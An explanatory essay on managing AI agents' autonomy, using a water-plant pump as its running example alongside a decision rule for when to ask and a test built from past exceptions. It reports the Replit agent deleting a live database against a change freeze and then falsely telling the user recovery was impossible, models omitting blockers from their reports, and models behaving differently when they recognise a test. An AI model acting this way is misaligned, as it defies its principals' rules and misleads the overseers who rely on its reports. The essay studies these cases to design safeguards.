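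Replit's software-building AI agent provides a clear case of acting against a known rule. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes, telling it not to proceed without human approval. It then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, according to a Fortune (2025) report based on his posts. The agent later wrote that it had violated his instructions. It also wrote, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

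The agent's account of why it deleted the data is poor evidence, as people's accounts of their own reasons often are. It said it had panicked, which explains little. It could recite the instruction later, but that doesn't prove the instruction influenced it when it deleted the data. Still, the rule was not tacit, because Lemkin had clearly stated it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that a model could call an action harmful when asked about it separately and still take that action.

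The agent already has the rule, so more documentation does not fix this failure. Replit separated its agent's development databases from the ones customers rely on, improved its tools for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures work even if the agent ignores its instructions. The water plant could similarly set the pump's controls to reject a restart on a freezing morning until maintenance confirms it.

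Such a lock has no judgment either. If the tank were about to overflow and maintenance didn't answer, the lock would cause a flood, so the plant would need to let a shift supervisor override it.

Better training can also reduce this kind of failure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. That is a big improvement, but a company should still back up any database it lets an agent access.

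### Roles and instructions that change conduct

Making an agent responsible for a result can change what it does, though repeating a rule may achieve little. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Treating enough of the 100 test patients to catch 95% of cases would alone cost an average of $1,080 per patient.

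In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most five points for two less capable models.

Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were also less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their part of the job. The single agent's average advantage over the teams was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

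Having the agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system in a document and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent for every model.

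The document alone had a smaller effect. It seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious, but it did not make them test the program more often or find more problems. With Mythos Preview, making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety led the agents to test more often and find more problems. Giving the team a group chat did too, although the chat only partly closed the gap in sepsis cases caught.

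This is good evidence that a stated role changes how models act, at least for Claude models, the only ones Srinivasan and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence that a role improves judgment, because a program can catch more sepsis by treating more people, and the experiment does not show how much a hospital should spend to do that. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same remedy worked for most models, but differences in testing and fixing explained less of the gap.

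An agent can also make people more likely to leave a problem to someone else. One Team Agent user said that when the agent reacted to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and stayed silent.

Instructions can also change what an agent reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, says that in two tests these models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls such omissions "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced them. The pump skill could likewise require the agent to list anything it could not check before a restart, such as whether there was ice on the housing.

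### When to ask

Asking about everything would prevent most mistakes, but then the agent would save nobody any work. A simple rule balances the two costs. The agent should ask if

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that acting without asking would be a mistake, L is the loss the mistake would cause, and c is the loss from asking. An agent that acts without asking loses p × L on average. An agent that asks loses c but avoids the mistake, provided that whoever answers knows what to do.

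Suppose a wrong restart costs the plant $50,000 in repairs, and a call to maintenance costs $200 in staff time and delay. The agent should ask maintenance whenever p, the probability that a restart is wrong, is above 200 / 50,000, or 0.4%. On a freezing morning, an agent that has read the veteran's warning might put p at 2%. The expected loss from restarting is then $1,000, so it asks. An agent with only the manual sees a cleared alarm and an instruction to restart, and might put p at 0.1%. Its expected loss from restarting is $50, so it restarts the pump.

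Both agents apply the rule correctly. The agent with only the manual does not know that the alarm can clear while the fault remains, so it has no reason to ask. Telling it to ask whenever it is unsure would not help, because it is not unsure. Missing knowledge therefore causes wrong actions and also keeps the agent from recognizing that it should ask.

The cost of asking can change quickly. If the tank is nearly full, waiting for an answer might add a 10% chance of a flood that costs $30,000. That adds $3,000 to c, raising it to $3,200, so the agent should ask only if p is above 6.4%. If p is 2%, it should restart the pump without asking. The veteran chose the same action when she corrected the agent's response for the freezing morning when the tank was about to overflow.

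The value of asking also depends on the quality of the answer. If the people who remain after the veteran retires would catch only half of the mistakes, a question is worth half as much, and the agent should ask only if p × L is more than twice c.

Managers should set L and c where they can, because an agent may not know that a damaged bearing takes three weeks to fail or that a night call costs double. They should check the agent's estimate of p by comparing how often it expected to be wrong with how often it was.

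### A test built from past exceptions

The plant's history contains better test cases than most public benchmarks. The useful cases are times when an experienced operator departed from the manual, stopped to ask somebody, or later wished she had. For each case, staff would gather the information she could have had at the time and leave out anything written later. She and another operator would then separately write down what the agent should do. If they disagreed, the plant could accept either answer or count asking the supervisor as correct. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions also disagreed, so there may not be a single right answer.

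The plant has to keep these cases out of everything the agent can read or learn from, including the logs it searches, the examples in its skills and any fine-tuning data. Otherwise the agent may look up what the veteran did. Some cases should go beyond what the skill covers. If the skill mentions only freezing air, a case with ice on the housing on a mild morning will test whether the agent can use the reason behind the warning.

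Each case needs several runs with the added knowledge and several without it, all using the same model and harness. SkillsBench compared runs with and without skills in a similar way. The agent must also be able to ask questions during the test. Someone can play the maintenance team and tell the agent only what the team would have known that morning.

Staff would then count wrong actions and needless questions separately. The test needs plenty of ordinary mornings, or an agent could get a perfect score by always asking. Exceptions will be more common in the test than in real life, so the plant has to adjust the results to their normal frequency. The table shows this adjustment for 1,000 cleared alarms with 20 exceptions, using invented results and the costs above.

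| Agent | Wrong restarts | Questions that were needed | Needless questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With only the manual | 14 | 6 | 10 | $703,200 |
| With the pump skill | 4 | 16 | 150 | $233,200 |
| With an improved skill | 1 | 19 | 150 | $83,800 |
| Always asks | 0 | 20 | 980 | $200,000 |

The agent with only the manual handles the pump safely 98.6% of the time, yet it is by far the most expensive. The agent with the first version of the skill prevents ten wrong restarts but still costs more than asking every time. It handles 834 alarms alone and gets four wrong. That error rate, 0.48%, is just above the 0.4% at which it should ask. The plant should let the agent decide alone only after somebody has improved the skill.

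The same cases can help show why an agent failed. If it acts correctly once it has the veteran's warning, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it has the warning and still restarts the pump, staff can describe that morning to it in a new session and ask whether the warning applies. If it says no, it has not recognized the situation, and the skill may need a clearer reason or another example. If it says yes, more text is unlikely to help, and the plant should restrict what the agent can do. This diagnosis is not certain, because the question draws attention to the warning.

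The test can include only recorded information. Staff should mark the mornings when the veteran acted on an unrecorded sound, because those mornings show where the agent needs a microphone or a person in the room.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The plant should therefore keep checking a random sample of the agent's real decisions.

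### Widening authority in steps

Several of Team Agent's users thought an agent should earn its autonomy, as a new employee does. One compared it to a junior colleague who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Another said of Team Agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some teams set up their own stages for giving the agent autonomy. One kept it to low-stakes tasks within the team's chat, where members could correct any mistakes.

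Qadri and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test whether it reduces errors. In a person, skill at hard tasks usually suggests competence at easier ones, but one of their interview participants pointed out that agents can be excellent at finding software faults and still get social norms wrong. An organization should therefore widen an agent's authority for one kind of decision at a time.

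At the water plant, the agent might begin by recommending an action and leaving the decision to an operator. If it does well on the recorded mornings, it could restart the pump by itself on mild, dry days when the tank is low, and ask the operator on all other days. It could restart the pump by itself on freezing mornings only after passing a test on those.

How much evidence the plant needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.4%, the plant would have to see it handle about 750 similar cases without a mistake, because an agent with a 0.4% error rate has a 5% chance of a run that long (0.996^750). The pump has about 100 cleared alarms a year, so this would take more than seven years of live operation. Recorded mornings can supply some of the cases, but the plant will never have 750 icy mornings to test on.

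Limiting the damage from mistakes may be easier than proving that they are rare. Suppose the plant installs a cutoff that stops the motor before a bad restart can ruin it, and the loss falls from $50,000 to $5,000. The agent may now act alone if its error rate is below 4%, which about 75 cases without a mistake would be enough to show. Replit's better tools for restoring data have a similar effect, since a deletion does much less damage if somebody can reverse it.

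The agent should also lose some of its authority when the conditions it was tested under change. After the plant installs a new model, updates the harness or replaces the pump, the agent should go back to asking until it has passed the recorded cases again. If a fitter has moved the dripping pipe, the veteran or her successor has to revise the answers to those cases before the agent is retested.
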